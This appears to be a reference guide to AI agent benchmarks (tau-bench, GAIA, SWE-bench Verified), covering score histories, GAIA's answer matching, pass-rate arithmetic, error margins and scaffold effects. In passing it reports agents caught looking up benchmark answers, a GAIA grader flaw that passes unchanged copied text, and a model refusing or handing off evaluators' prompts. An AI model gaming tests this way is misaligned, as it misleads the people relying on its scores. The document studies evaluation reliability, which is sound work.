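| Retail (tau2) | June 2025 | GPT-4.1 | 74% | Barres and colleagues |
| Retail (tau2) | 2025 model | GPT-5 | 81.6% | tau2 leaderboard |
| Airline (tau) | June 2024 | GPT-4o | 35.2% | Yao and colleagues |
| Airline (tau2) | June 2025 | GPT-4.1 | 56% | Barres and colleagues |
| Airline (tau2) | 2025 model | GPT-5 | 62.5% | tau2 leaderboard |
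| Telecom (tau2) | June 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | Barres and colleagues |
| Telecom (tau2) | 2025 model | GPT-5 | 95.8% | tau2 leaderboard |
| Telecom (tau2) | Late 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 99.1% | Artificial Analysis |
| Banking (tau3) | March 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | ZenML |
| Banking (tau3) | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | ZenML |
| Banking (tau3) | Late 2026 | Qwen3.8 Max | 51.3% | Artificial Analysis |

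JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2 both score 99.1% on Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, equivalent to failing one task in 114, and GLM-4.7-Flash scores 98.8%. None of the three is among the strongest models of 2026, so buyers can no longer use the test to tell which model is better. The top scores on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* are also close, with Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%, but the best agents still fail about half the time on that test.

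A high telecom score does not mean that an agent is good at customer service in general. LLM Reference's *tau-bench* lists the results that the German company Aleph Alpha published for its model Kolibri-1: 94.7% in telecom, 76.7% in airline, 69.9% in retail and 38.1% in banking. The telecom score may be high partly because of how Barres and colleagues made the telecom policy. They had language models write it from the finished tasks and their solutions, so it covers exactly the faults that the agent will meet, which few real manuals do.

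### Why scores from different versions do not compare

The table shows the general direction of progress, but the difference between two rows does not measure how much the agents improved. GPT-4o's 61.2% and GPT-4.1's 74% come from different versions of the retail test, with different models playing the customer. The later fixes also affect comparisons, because correcting a wrong answer key can change whether an agent passes a task even if the agent itself hasn't changed.

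The version of tau-bench behind a score is often hard to identify. Anyone can still run the 2024 software, although it now carries a warning, quoted in Future AGI's *tau bench explained*, that its tasks "are not updated". Tau3-bench is version 1.0.0 of a program that is still called tau2. *MAD-OPD* (2026), a paper on training methods, reports a "τ²-Bench" score measured with the 75 or more fixes from the 2026 release. That score averages retail, airline and telecom, whereas other developers use the same name for a score on telecom alone.

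The test setup can differ even when the tasks are the same. *MAD-OPD* uses Claude Opus 4.6 as the simulated user, while Barres and colleagues used GPT-4.1. *MAD-OPD* stops a trial after 300 steps, and the tau2 leaderboard stops one after 100 messages. The *Tau2* version in Inspect Evals, the UK AI Security Institute's collection of tests, has no limit unless the person running it sets one.

These differences do not always matter much. Inspect Evals ran GPT-5 with GPT-4.1 as the simulated user and got 82.5% in retail (81.6% on the leaderboard), 93.9% in telecom (95.8%) and 58.0% in airline (62.5%). Chance alone could easily produce the larger gap in airline, which had 50 tasks and one attempt at each. Inspect Evals warns against comparing its banking scores with the leaderboard's, because its agents search the bank's documents with a simpler tool, and Sierra had found that the search method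 affects the score.

In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) moved to version 1.0.1 of the banking test, which has revised tasks and no longer wrongly fails some agents that run into trouble and then recover. The rise from 37.4% in May to 51.3% late in the year spans this change, so some of it may come from the new version of the test rather than from better models. The firm reported that most models moved by less than a point on its composite index. But banking made up only 14% of the index when it was added in June, and at that weight a seven-point change in banking moves the index by about one point.

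Artificial Analysis had replaced the telecom test with the harder banking test to separate the leading models better. In September, it replaced banking with AutomationBench-AA, whose 657 private tasks cover more kinds of office work. Unlike tau-bench, this test gives partial credit, but a task scores zero if the agent breaks a rule. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% and fully completed 41.6% of the tasks without breaking a rule. The 41.6% is more comparable to a tau-bench pass rate, including a banking score, because the 68.5% includes credit for partly finished tasks.

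## GAIA: research questions with one short answer

In a GAIA task, the agent receives one question, sometimes with a file attached, and must answer with a number, a few words or a short list. It may use any tools its developer provides, including the live web.

Mialon and colleagues built GAIA from tasks that any patient person could finish, because models already did well on professional exams but still failed at such tasks. Other test makers in 2023 were mostly looking for questions that are harder for people, such as problems in law or science. Mialon and colleagues compare their questions to proof of work, a computing technique in which a problem takes real effort to solve and almost none to check.

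One question is how many patients enrolled in a 2018 clinical trial on acne, according to a US government website (the answer is 90). Another is how far the butterfat content of a pint of ice cream, shown in an image, is from the federal standard (+4.6 percent). A third is what a fast-food chain's total sales were, excluding drinks, according to an attached spreadsheet ($89,706.00).

### Making the questions

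Mialon and colleagues wrote the first questions themselves, then paid annotators from the data company Surge AI to write more. The annotators had to choose sources unlikely to disappear, such as Wikipedia, and make sure the answer was not already online in plain text. Two other annotators then answered each question independently. Of 623 new questions, 68% were sound as written, but only 47% of the hardest ones were. Mialon and colleagues repaired or dropped the rest, leaving 466. Each question took about two hours of annotators' time.

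GAIA sorts its questions into three levels by the number of steps and tools the annotators needed. The answers to the validation questions are public, while developers must upload their agents' answers to the test questions to a leaderboard for scoring. The 2023 paper reports 166 validation questions and 300 test questions, but later users of the data, including *SCOPE* (2025), report 165 and 301.

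| Level | What a person typically needs | Questions | Public | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At most one tool and 5 steps | 146 | 53 | 93 |
| 2 | Several tools and 5 to 10 steps | 245 | 86 | 159 |
| 3 | Any number of tools and steps | 75 | 26 | 49 |

The boundaries between levels are loose. For example, the acne question is at Level 1, although its annotator listed eight steps. Agents may also struggle with steps that people find easy, such as reading a picture or operating a web page.

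### The astronaut question, step by step

One Level 3 question starts from NASA's Astronomy Picture of the Day for January 21, 2006, in which one astronaut looks much smaller than the other. The agent must identify which member of the smaller astronaut's NASA recruitment group had spent the least time in space as of August 2023, excluding anyone who never flew, and give that time in minutes.

1. Find the picture. It shows Alan Bean on the Moon during the Apollo 12 mission, with the photographer, Pete Conrad, reflected in Bean's visor. The smaller astronaut is therefore Conrad.
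2. Find Conrad's group. He was one of the nine members of Group 2. Bean was in Group 3, so an agent that picks the larger figure will search the wrong list.
3. Look up how long each of the nine spent in space. Elliot See died in a plane crash before his first mission, so the agent has to leave him out.
4. Compare the other eight. Ed White flew only once, on Gemini 4 in 1965, and his 4 days, 1 hour and 56 minutes are the shortest total.
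5. Convert the time to minutes: 4 × 1,440 + 60 + 56 = 5,876.
6. Write the last name, a semicolon and the number. The answer key has "White; 5876".

None of this requires expertise, but a mistake at almost any step produces a wrong answer, and the agent gets no signal that it has made a mistake.

### Near-exact matching

GAIA's standard prompt asks for a final answer without articles, abbreviations or units, unless the question specifies otherwise. The scoring code, which Hugging Face hosts, compares the answer with the answer key. If the key is a number, the code strips dollar signs, percent signs and commas from the answer and checks whether the two numbers are equal. If the key contains a comma or a semicolon, the code splits both texts at every comma and semicolon and compares the pieces in order. For any other key, it ignores spaces, punctuation and capitalization.

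The astronaut key is a list of two pieces, so the code would grade possible answers as follows.

| Answer | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| White; 5876 | Pass | Both pieces match |
| white, 5876 | Pass | Capitals and the type of separator make no difference |
| Ed White; 5876 | Fail | The name has to match in full |
| White; 5876 minutes | Fail | The second piece is not a plain number |
| White; 5,876 | Fail | The extra comma makes three pieces |

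Only the last answer follows the question's instruction to use commas as thousands separators, but an agent has to ignore that instruction to pass.

The code can also pass a wrong answer. In one public question, the agent has to recover the sentence "The seagull glided peacefully to my chair" from text with spaces in the wrong places. Since the code removes all spaces before comparing answers, an agent could copy the text back unchanged and pass. A user, amedhat, pointed this out in *Mistake in gaia's scoring function*, and a member of GAIA's team replied that they had "completely missed" that question when designing the code.

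A right answer may also rest on wrong reasoning. An agent that mistook the reflected astronaut for Neil Armstrong would still answer "White; 5876", because Armstrong was in Group 2 as well. Mialon and colleagues chose not to grade how an agent reached its answer, because many methods can be correct and they saw no simple way to grade them. A user relying on the agent's account of the photograph would still want to know about the mistake.

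### People and GPT-4 in 2023

In the original experiments, people answered 92% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4 with plugins (add-on tools for browsing, calculation and reading files) answered 15% correctly.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% |
| GPT-4 with plugins | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% |
| AutoGPT, running on GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% |
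| First page of search results | 7.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Average time for people | 6.8 min | 10.5 min | 17.7 min |

GPT-4 with plugins usually took less than a minute, but the experimenters chose the plugins for each question by hand. AutoGPT, a scaffold that chose its own tools, did much worse.

The human score of 92% is also somewhat inflated. It comes from the annotators who checked the questions, and it counts only questions on which at least one of the two checkers matched the answer key. Of the people who wrote and checked the questions, 26% reported a master's degree and 17% a doctorate. The score is therefore a fair estimate of how careful graduates do on clear questions, but probably too high for the general public.

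### From 15% to 93%

Agents took about two and a half years to pass the human score. OpenAI's Deep Research, released in February 2025, reached 67.4%. *JoyAgent-JDGenie*, published in October 2025 by a team at the Chinese retailer JD.com, reports results on both the public and the hidden questions. The later scores below come from GAIA's official leaderboard and from Klu's *GAIA (General AI Assistants)*, which keeps a dated copy of the leaderboard's entries.

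| Date | System | Score | Questions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | GPT-4 with plugins | 15% | All | Mialon and colleagues |
| February 2025 | OpenAI Deep Research | 67.4% | Public | *JoyAgent-JDGenie* |
| October 2025 | JoyAgent | 75.2% | Public | *JoyAgent-JDGenie* |
| October 2025 | JoyAgent | 67.1% | Hidden | *JoyAgent-JDGenie* |
| March 2026 | Alibaba Cloud's OPS-Agentic-Search | 92.4% | Hidden | Klu |
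| June 2026 | CustomGPT.ai Research Lab | 93.4% | Hidden | GAIA |

JoyAgent scored eight points lower on the hidden questions than on the public ones. The two sets have almost the same mix of difficulty levels, so that can't explain the drop. Chance may explain some of it, but the team had also compared several designs and search engines on the public questions and reported the best combination. Selecting the best result this way tends to favour a combination that happens to suit those questions.

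Many papers still report only the public score. *Agent KB* (2025) gives two reasons: earlier papers did the same, and its method needs the correct answers while the agent is being improved. GAIA's team has closed the leaderboard for the public questions because it was "no longer informative".

The top systems on the hidden leaderboard are elaborate. Alibaba Cloud's entry combines models from six families, according to Steel.dev. CustomGPT.ai, a company that sells tools for building agents, describes its own entry in *CustomGPT.ai Reaches #1 on GAIA with a Provider-Agnostic Agent Harness* (2026). It trained no model and spent about $30,000 over five months on a scaffold for models anyone can buy. The scaffold checks every step and has seven ways to fetch a web page in case some fail. By contrast, Claude Opus 4 scored 64.9% on the public questions in Princeton University's *GAIA Benchmark*,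 which runs models in standard scaffolds. Claude Opus 4 dates from May 2025, so the gap between it and the top systems reflects newer models as well as better scaffolds.

### Resistance to gaming

Mialon and colleagues argued that GAIA would be harder to game than most benchmarks. They were right about guessing, because an agent that has to produce "5876" can't pick it from a list of options, as it could in a multiple-choice test. A few questions are easier to guess. One Rubik's cube puzzle asks for the two colours of a missing edge piece, and a cube has only 12 edge pieces, so a blind guess would succeed about once in 12 tries.

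Their second argument was that the answers did not appear in plain text online. This stopped being true for the public questions when they were published with their answers, though the hidden answers are better protected. Kapoor and colleagues have caught agents looking up the answers to other benchmarks.

The GAIA paper also argues that anyone can read an agent's reasoning to check that it did the work. But submitting the reasoning to the leaderboard is optional, and the scoring code grades only the answers, so the safeguard works only if entrants submit the reasoning and someone chooses to read it.

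Developers can still game GAIA gradually without seeing the answers, because each submission returns a score. They can keep the changes that raise it and drop the others. JoinAI's score rose from 86.7% to 90.7% over four listed versions, and CustomGPT.ai had scored 92.0% less than two weeks before its record. These gains may come entirely from better agents, but checking that would require testing the same agents on new questions.

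Mialon and colleagues expected this sort of decay. They called static benchmarks "broken benchmarks in the making" and suggested replacing faulty questions every year. But the 2026 scores are still based on the 2023 questions.

### Solving GAIA as a milestone

The 2023 paper claimed that the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) depends on a system being as robust as the average person on questions like these. It added that a system able to solve GAIA would arguably count as a "competent" general AI, one level above ChatGPT on a scale that Google DeepMind researchers proposed.

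Agents have reached the human level by the paper's measure. The rise from 15% to 93% is strong evidence that they can find and combine facts from several sources, which they could rarely do in 2023. It is weak evidence of general ability, because every task is a research question and developers spent months fitting their scaffolds to that format. CustomGPT.ai says its record does not amount to AGI or mean that its agent is better than people in general.

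Mialon and colleagues also distinguish partial automation, which still needs a person to catch errors, from full automation, which does not. They point out that even a 1% error rate can keep a system from full automation. CustomGPT.ai's agent got 281 of the 301 hidden questions right. Someone who used it for similar research would get a wrong answer to about one question in 15, and would have to check every answer unless the agent could flag the doubtful ones.

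### What GAIA omits

Agents on GAIA only read information, because Mialon and colleagues did not want test runs to spam real websites. A mistake therefore loses the agent one point but harms nobody, so the score does not measure whether the agent would be careful with actions it could not undo.

The test also involves no conversation with a user. Each question is detailed enough to allow only one answer, which makes some read unnaturally. Mialon and colleagues acknowledge that a real user would ask something vaguer, and that a useful assistant would then cite its sources or pick the most trustworthy one, but GAIA gives no credit for either. All the questions are in English, and many depend on English web pages.

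GAIA also has no fixed set of web pages, so agents tested in 2023 and 2026 faced different versions of the web. Some questions specify a date for this reason, such as "August 2023" in the astronaut question, but a date does not help if the page is gone. In July 2026, Hugging Face user anivenu judged 27 of the 165 public questions defective, most often because a source had changed or the wording did not lead to the official answer (*GAIA-Verified*, 2026). As sources change, an agent's score can fall even if the agent stays the same.

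### Gaia2

Gaia2, Meta's successor to GAIA, replaces research questions with requests that the agent carries out in simulated apps, for example by sending an email or changing a calendar. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) tested agents on 128 Gaia2 scenarios and lists 101 tools for them, compared with five for GAIA. The 101 tools include ones for searching emails, adding calendar events and putting goods in a shopping cart.

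The apps also change while the agent is working, so one of the tools waits for a notification. Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* has separate categories for carrying out instructions, searching, handling ambiguous requests, adapting to changes, acting on time, coping with noise and working with other agents. Gaia2 adds the actions that GAIA left out and gives every agent the same starting conditions, but it no longer tests whether an agent can navigate the real web.

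## The arithmetic of pass rates and how scores are reported

GAIA, tau-bench and SWE-bench all grade each trial as a pass or a fail, so the same formulas work for all three. If an agent passes c of n trials at a task, three figures can summarise the result. Yao and colleagues define each figure as an average over all the tasks in a benchmark.

- pass^1, also written pass@1, is the ordinary pass rate, c/n.
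- pass@k is the chance that at least one of k trials passes.
- pass^k is the chance that all k trials pass.

Pass@k comes from research on code generation, where a program can test each attempt and keep one that works. Pass^k suits jobs like customer service, where each customer expects the first attempt to succeed.

The formulas for estimating them from n trials are:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

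pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. The first formula is 1 minus the share of those choices in which every trial failed, and the second is the share in which every trial passed.

For example, if an agent passes four of five trials at a task and k is 3, there are ten ways to choose three of the trials. Four of those choices leave out the failure, so pass^3 is 4/10, or 0.4. Because only one trial failed, every choice includes at least one pass, so pass@3 is 1.0.

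Cubing the task's pass rate of 0.8 is simpler and gives 0.51, but it overestimates pass^k on average. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of passing a task has a 25% chance of passing twice in a row. In a test of two trials, it will pass both a quarter of the time, and squaring its pass rate gives 1. Half the time it will pass one, and squaring gives 0.25. The rest of the time it will pass neither, and squaring gives 0. The squares average 0.375, which is too high. The formula above gives 1 when both trials pass and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.25.

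### The steady and the erratic agent at k = 8

The steady agent from the start of this reference passes the same six tasks out of ten every time, and the erratic agent has a 60% chance of passing each task.

| | pass^1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady agent | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Erratic agent | 60% | 99.9% | 1.7% |

Raising the pass rate to the eighth power gives 1.7%, which is correct for the erratic agent but far too low for the steady one. For most agents, pass^8 is between the eighth power and the pass rate itself. GPT-4o passed 61.2% of tau-bench's retail trials. The eighth power of that is 2%, but the model's measured pass^8 was about 25%.

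The eighth power of the pass rate gives the chance of serving eight customers whose requests are drawn at random from a large mix of similar tasks. Both agents have a 60% chance with each customer, so both have a 1.7% chance of serving all eight. The steady agent fails because at least one customer will probably ask for something it can't do. Pass^8 instead measures the chance of serving all eight when they make the same request.

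Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends choosing the measure in which failure has the same consequences as it would in the real job. For pass@k, a benchmark's grader identifies the successful attempt using an answer key or hidden tests, which a user doesn't have.

A developer can also count the tasks that an agent passes dependably. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, tested GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, on 27 GAIA questions. It passed 17 of them in a single run. The researchers estimated from repeated runs that its chance of passing was above 90% on only about six.

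### Two sources of chance error

Chance affects a pass rate in two ways. Other tasks of the same kind might have been easier or harder for the agent, and the agent could have done better or worse on another run of the same tasks.

The standard error measures how far a score typically is from its true value. For one run of N tasks with pass rate p, it is √(p(1 − p)/N), which covers both kinds of chance. The true value is usually within two standard errors of the score.

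| Score | A benchmark of this size | Standard error | Range of two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of 500 tasks | SWE-bench Verified | 1.8 points | 76–84% |
| 65% of 165 tasks | GAIA, public questions | 3.7 points | 58–72% |
| 54% of 50 tasks | tau-bench, airline | 7.0 points | 40–68% |

Running the agent again reduces only the second kind of error. With n runs of each task, the square of the standard error is

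V/N + W/(nN)

where V is the variance of the agent's success rate from task to task, and W is the average of q(1 − q), with q the success rate on a single task. More runs increase n, which appears only in the second term.

V is 0.24 and W is 0 for the steady agent, while V is 0 and W is 0.24 for the erratic one. On a 50-task benchmark, both agents' pass rates have a standard error of 6.9 points after one run. After five runs, the erratic agent's standard error falls to 3.1 points. The steady agent's stays at 6.9 because it gets the same results every time, so only adding tasks would reduce the error.

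Someone comparing two agents on exactly these 500 tasks can ignore the first term, as Kher and colleagues do by treating the set of questions as fixed. A buyer who wants to predict performance on other tasks needs both terms. The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent, but nearly half of SWE-bench Verified comes from Django. An agent that is good at Django gains on many tasks at once, so the true standard error is probably more than 1.8 points.

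Small improvements take many runs to confirm. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) found that SWE-bench Verified scores typically varied from run to run with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. They calculated that, with this much variation, a developer needs nine runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 2 points at the usual 5% significance level, and 36 runs of each for a gain of 1 point. They also note that most researchers run each task once, and that few papers include the number of runs behind a score.

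Comparing two agents task by task can also help show whether one is better. Suppose one passes 400 of 500 tasks and the other passes 410 of the same 500. Treating the results as two separate samples gives the 2-point difference a standard error of 2.5 points, so it could easily be chance. But only the tasks on which the agents disagree affect the difference. If the second agent passes 12 tasks that the first fails, and fails two that the first passes, the standard error is 0.7 points and the improvement is probably real. If those numbers are 60 and 50, the standard error is 2.1 points and the improvement could easily be chance. The totals are the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell which case applies unless the developer publishes the result for each task.

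### When an agent has not failed yet

The standard error formula gives zero for a perfect score, as if the agent could never fail. The rule of three is a better guide. Under this rule, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n after n independent trials without a failure, because an agent with failure rate f passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − f)^n, which drops to 5% when f is about 3/n.

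An agent that passed all 50 of tau-bench's airline tasks could still fail 6% of similar requests, and one that passed all 114 telecom tasks could still fail 2.6%. To show that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 requests, a tester would need about 3,000 passes in a row, which is more tasks than any of the three benchmarks has. Repeating 50 tasks 60 times each would not be a substitute, because the agent might fail on requests unlike those 50.

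The approximation 3/n overstates the limit when n is very small. After five passes in five trials at one task, it puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 60%, while the exact limit is 45%, which is still high for a task the agent has passed every time.

### One model in two scaffolds

The tester's choices can change a score by much more than chance does. Kapoor and colleagues built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard to make these choices visible. They found only two of their nine benchmarks on which anyone had previously tested four or more of their nine models in the same scaffold.

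The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's software gives each task to a scaffold and collects its answer. It runs tasks in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines, logs every call to a model and adds up the cost. In 2025, Kapoor and colleagues ran 21,730 trials for about $40,000, including trials on GAIA's public questions, tau-bench's airline tasks and 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They ran most combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark only once because repeats were too expensive. According to the leaderboard's home page, *HAL*, the total has since reached 26,597, but the team has paused adding new models to work on measuring reliability.

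On GAIA, the team compared its own scaffold, the HAL Generalist Agent, with Open Deep Research, which Hugging Face designed for research questions. The scores below come from *GAIA Benchmark*, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *HF Open Deep Research* page and its pages for individual models, such as *Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025)*.

| Model and reasoning effort | HAL Generalist Agent | Cost | Open Deep Research | Cost |
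|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.5% | $178 | 30.9% | $452 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, high | 68.5% | $562 | 25.5% | $1,474 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high | 64.2% | $122 | 35.8% | $114 |
| o4-mini, low | 58.2% | $73 | 47.9% | $81 |
| o4-mini, high | 54.5% | $59 | 55.8% | $185 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.7% | $74 | 50.3% | $110 |

Switching scaffolds changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by 44 points and GPT-4.1's by less than one. Sonnet 4.5 led GPT-4.1 by 25 points in the first scaffold but trailed it by 19 in the second. Each score has a standard error of about 4 points, so chance can't explain either gap.

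The general-purpose scaffold is not always better. Sonnet 4.5 passed 34% of the 50 SWE-bench tasks with it and 68% with SWE-Agent, a scaffold designed for repairing code. The table also doesn't show why the Claude models did so badly in Open Deep Research. Kapoor and colleagues warn that a scaffold can fail without reporting an error, for example when a provider limits how many requests it accepts, and the benchmark then counts the technical fault as a wrong answer. Claude Opus 4's score of 30.3% in one run at its ordinary setting looks like the result of such a fault, because it scored 57.6% in another run at that setting, in Open Deep Research, and 64.9% at high effort in the general-purpose scaffold.

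Reasoning effort, the amount of reasoning text a model may generate before it acts, is hard to compare between companies. In these tests, "high" gave Anthropic's models 4,096 tokens, while OpenAI doesn't publish what its settings mean. Kapoor and colleagues compared a higher setting with a lower one in 36 pairs of runs, and in 21 of them the higher setting did no better. Most comparisons used a single run per setting, some on only a few dozen tasks, so chance probably explains some of those results. The results are weak evidence about 2026 models, which developers often test with far more reasoning.

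A model's name may not show which version was tested. Kapoor and colleagues found that Together AI, a company that runs other developers' models, had switched its DeepSeek R1 service to a newer version without changing the name, so scores from before and after the switch are for different models. On tau-bench, the score can also depend on which model plays the customer.

The costs in the table matter to a buyer as much as the scores do. Sonnet 4.5 cost $1.45 per correct answer in one scaffold and $8.86 in the other. On eight of the nine benchmarks, the most expensive run did no better than a cheaper agent or a mix of cheaper agents.

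### One attempt, the best attempt or a vote

A developer that runs an agent several times can publish the average or the best result. The best result will be higher than the average if scores vary between runs, even when the agent stays the same. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, the best of five will on average be 1.7 points above the agent's true pass rate. The GAIA paper reports averages over runs where possible, but the leaderboard lists only the best of these runs.

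An agent can also make many attempts and submit the most common answer. OpenAI's Deep Research scored 67.4% on GAIA with one attempt per question. Steel.dev lists 72.6% for a version that took 64 attempts and chose the answer by consensus. Unlike a pass@64 score, a user could get this result without knowing the correct answers, but it takes roughly 64 times as much computing as one attempt.

### The small print in 2026

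Developers describe some of these choices in notes to their announcements or in a system card. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Digital Applied (2026) reports that Anthropic generally used maximum reasoning effort and averaged five trials. Anthropic took its rivals' scores from their own publications rather than rerunning the models, so its comparisons can mix scaffolds. R&D World reports that on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in OpenAI's own Codex scaffold. The 0.9-point difference could easily come from the scaffolds.

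The 84.3% is also the combined score of two models. Anthropic released Fable 5 with safeguards that hand some requests, such as those about cyberattacks, to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Digital Applied reports that this happened in 20.9% of Fable 5's Terminal-Bench trials. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, scored 88.0%. Anthropic found that fewer than 5% of ordinary sessions trigger a handover, so most customers will see handovers less often than they occurred in the benchmark, though customers who work on computer security may see them more often.

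*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations also could not fully evaluate Fable 5, because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one test, ProgramBench, the handover rate was 100%.

Some announcements include margins of error. Vellum cites a score of 52.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific investigations, with standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points for each model. Fable 5 scored 24.7%, so the improvement is far too large to be due to chance. Claude Opus 5 scored 29.0%, and its 4-point lead over Fable 5 could be due to chance. Opus 5 scored 30.0% on the public leaderboard, which uses three trials and the Claude Code scaffold, so the different set-up made little difference in this case.

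Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports margins of error and effort settings with its scores on a test of software work. Fable 5 scored 65.5%, plus or minus 6.2 points. The next four models scored between 40.8% and 45.3%, each with a margin of more than 6 points, so their order means little. They also ran at different effort settings, with Opus 4.8 at high and Opus 4.7 at maximum.

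An average of five trials is more precise than a single run, but it doesn't show how consistent the agent is. Fable 5 scored 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified. According to Agentpedia, that score is an average over five trials, so the agent failed 125 of 2,500 attempts at the benchmark's 500 tasks. Its pass^5, the share of tasks it solved in all five trials, would be 95% if it failed the same 25 tasks every time, but 75% if it failed 125 different tasks once each. Anthropic could calculate the actual figure from the trials it has already run.

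### What a score needs beside it

Readers can interpret a score only if they know what the developer tested, how many times, and how it arrived at the published number. The table lists the main details and gives them for Claude Opus 4's score of 64.9% on GAIA, as reported by the Holistic Agent Leaderboard.

| Item | Claude Opus 4 on GAIA |
|---|---|
| Model version | The May 2025 version |
| Scaffold | HAL Generalist Agent |
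| Reasoning effort | High, 4,096 tokens |
| Version of the test | The 165 public questions |
| Model playing the customer | None; GAIA has no customer |
| Trials per task | One |
| Average, best run or vote | The result of the only run |
| Standard error | 3.7 points, calculated from the score |
| pass^k | Needs at least two trials per task |
| Cost | $666 |
| Results for each task | In encrypted logs that anyone can download and unlock |

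This entry is more complete than most announcements, but it can't show whether the agent would answer the same questions correctly in a second run, which would have cost about another $666. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend that developers run benchmarks repeatedly and publish pass@k and pass^k alongside the average.

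## Experiments that repeat or vary the same task

Running an agent on the same task more than once shows how much of its score was luck. Changing a detail that should not matter, such as the wording of a request, shows whether the agent would still succeed with a slightly different customer. Two research groups ran such experiments on a large scale in 2026, one with SWE-bench Verified and the other with GAIA and tau-bench.

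### Ten runs of 500 repairs

Bjarnason and colleagues, at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, tested three models in two scaffolds and at two settings. They ran each combination ten times on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 trials. The models were Qwen3-32B, a medium-sized general model; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with further training for coding (not to be confused with the DeepSWE benchmark); and Devstral-2, a much larger coding model from the French company Mistral. One scaffold, nano-agent, was the researchers' own minimal program, which none of the models had used in training. The other, R2E-Gym, was the scaffold in which DeepSWE-preview was trained.

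Each agent's score varied across ten runs with the same setup. The gap between the lowest and highest scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination of model and scaffold. DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent averaged 31.4% and ranged from 28.8% to 32.4%. A developer who got the lowest score, made a change to the scaffold that had no effect, and then got the highest score could have reported a gain of 3.6 points.

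The results for single tasks varied much more than the totals.

| Agent | pass^5 | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 15.5% | 34.4% | 52.9% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 49.1% | 63.5% | 76.2% |

Subtracting pass^5 from pass@5 gives the share of tasks that an agent would pass at least once and fail at least once in five attempts. This is 37.4% for DeepSWE-preview, or about 187 of the 500 tasks, and 27.1% for Devstral-2, or about 135. DeepSWE-preview could solve more than half of the tasks at least once in five attempts, but fewer than a third of those every time.

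Bjarnason and colleagues infer that stronger models are more consistent, but their evidence is weak because it comes from two agents that differ in scaffold as well as model. A score close to 100% does limit how much results can vary, though. If trials are independent, an agent that passes 96% of 500 tasks, as Claude Opus 5 did in July 2026, can't have a standard deviation between runs of more than about 0.9 points. The widest spreads in the study are therefore a poor guide to how much scores vary at the top of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. They are more relevant to newer and harder tests, where the best agents still fail a third or half of the tasks.

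### Why temperature 0 does not make runs identical

At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every token it could write next. Raising a setting called temperature makes the model choose unlikely tokens more often. At temperature 0, it always chooses the most likely token, so the same input should produce the same output.

Half of the 60,000 trials ran at temperature 0, and their scores varied as much as those at the normal settings, or slightly more. One cause is rounding. Computers store each number with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. It rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A server that runs a language model handles many requests at once, and the size of each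 batch and the type of chip can change the order of the additions. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding error can decide which one the model writes.

Setting the temperature to 0 can also make an agent worse without making its results repeatable. DeepSWE-preview's average in nano-agent fell from 31.4% to 20.4% at temperature 0, and its ten runs still ranged from 18.2% to 21.4%. Devstral-2 scored 63.8% at temperature 0 and 63.5% at its normal setting, a difference that chance could easily explain.

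### How a small difference grows

Every token a model writes becomes part of its input for the next one, so one different token changes the probabilities of all later tokens. Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs to find the first token that differed. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median first difference was at the 5th token at the normal temperature and at the 56th at temperature 0. The runs usually diverged within the first 1% of their length.

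One task asks the agent to change Django's Paginator, which divides a long list into pages, so that a program can loop over the pages directly. In two runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens. The first run then planned to search for the Paginator class, and the second planned to check the Django source code. The first searched a single file, whose location it had guessed correctly, while the second searched a whole directory and studied the code more closely. The first run put the new method in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax, and failed. The second placed it correctly and passed.

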